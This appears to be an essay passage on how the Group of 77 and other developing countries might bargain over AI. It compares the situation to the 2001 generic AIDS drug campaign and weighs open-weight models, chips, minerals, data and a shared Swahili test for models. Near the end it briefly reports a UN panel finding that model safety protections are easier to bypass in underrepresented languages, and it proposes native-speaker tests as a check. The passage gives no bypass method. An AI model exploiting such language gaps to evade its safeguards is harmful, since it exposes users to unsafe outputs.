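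In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered the drug combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient per year. India did not then grant patents on medicines themselves, so its companies could legally copy them. The drug companies suing South Africa dropped their case in April after protests around the world, and the United States withdrew its complaint against Brazil in June. In November, the WTO's members declared at Doha that its patent rules should not prevent governments from protecting public health. African countries had negotiated for the declaration as a bloc, together with Brazil and India.

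Someone still had to buy the cheap drugs. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria began work in 2002 and has since disbursed more than $65 billion. In 2003, President George W. Bush promised $15 billion over five years. The number of people on treatment in low- and middle-income countries rose from about 400,000 in 2003 to 8 million in 2011.

The campaign succeeded mainly because there was a second supplier. Brazil could threaten to override a patent because it could make the drug itself or buy it from India, and a copied pill worked as well as the original. Poor countries were also asking for little. WTO rules already allowed governments to license copies without the patent holder's consent, so they were asking rich countries to stop punishing them for using that right. Africa accounted for only about 1% of the companies' worldwide sales. Activists in the United States and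 Europe also made the issue embarrassing for politicians there, who did not depend on African votes.

Open-weight models are the closest AI equivalent to Cipla's generic AIDS drugs. A narrow campaign might defend the right to download and adapt them, or ask American companies to let public clinics use last year's models cheaply. Either would cost the companies little revenue. A demand for the newest models or for large numbers of chips would be much harder to win, because China cannot yet supply most countries with chips. The US government also treats both as matters of national security, whereas treating AIDS patients in Malawi did not weaken the United States.

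### Why the members want different things

The members of the Group of 77 start from very different positions. The UAE already has American chips and wants more. India wants investment and buyers for its software. According to the United Nations, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024, and private investors rarely lend to countries at that stage. Many of those countries need electricity and internet connections before they can use even a free model. A large African fund would do little for the 48 vulnerable states outside Africa.

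The countries with the most to offer a negotiating group need it least. Suppose India could get a deal worth 50 alone, and nine poorer countries could each get one worth 2. Together the ten could get 80. If they split it equally, each would receive 8 and India would leave. If India took 55, the others would share 25, or nearly 3 each, and everyone would do better than alone. The Group of 77 rarely divides gains this way, because all its members must agree to its statements, which don't specify each country's share.

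China negotiates alongside the Group of 77, which calls itself "the Group of 77 and China" in joint statements. Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, connects AI with the UN's development goals, much as the group does. But Chinese companies also sell AI to the group's members, and China has its own AI organisation for them to join. A protest against coercive measures would help China against American chip controls but do little for a member such as Malawi. Some campaigners distrust both China and the United States. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* quotes a joint statement complaining that "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" dominate the world's AI systems.

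Washington can also offer countries separate deals. Costa Rica helped steer the 2025 UN resolution through the Assembly, and El Salvador co-chaired the Geneva Dialogue. Both joined the US-led Pax Silica in June 2026, less than two weeks before the Dialogue opened. The State Department then advertised grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, beginning with a trial in Panama's ports. The largest grant would be more than each vulnerable country would get if the UN fund were split equally among them, and Washington already has the money.

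### Bargaining without compute

Sceptics think that countries without compute have no leverage. The United States and China have most of the world's compute, so a Group of 77 boycott would hardly affect either country's ability to train models.

Supporters of collective action reply that developing countries have votes, minerals, markets and data. WTO members have agreed since 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and American companies want that policy made permanent. Any WTO member can block a decision, and India, South Africa and Indonesia resisted a permanent ban on these duties for years. But in July 2025 Indonesia promised to support one as part of a trade deal that lowered American tariffs on Indonesian goods.

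Minerals have given single countries more leverage than groups. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines about 70% of the world's cobalt. It stopped exports in February 2025, and the price more than doubled within a year. But this gave it no leverage over American AI, because cobalt goes mostly into batteries and Chinese companies refine most of it. In December 2025 the Congolese government signed its own minerals partnership with Washington, whose help it wanted in a war with rebels backed by Rwanda. In September 2026 its foreign minister told the UN Security Council that developing countries must not become "mere users" of other people's technology (Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026)).

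Local data and markets are more promising. The *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) from the South Centre, a think tank that belongs to developing countries, warns that these countries may come to depend on foreign systems trained on their own data. Governments could charge for hospital or farm records, or exchange them for free use of the resulting model. They would have to agree on terms with each other first, since a company refused by one country could often get similar records from its neighbour.

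A shared standard would be an easier start. The UN panel found that models perform worse in many underrepresented languages and that users can sometimes bypass safety protections more easily in those languages. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* says that countries can check this with tests written by native speakers. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could write one test in Swahili and require any model they buy for schools or clinics to pass it. A company would then have to fix its model only once to sell in all three countries. The test would take translators, engineers and a little computing power, and the governments could use it without US permission.
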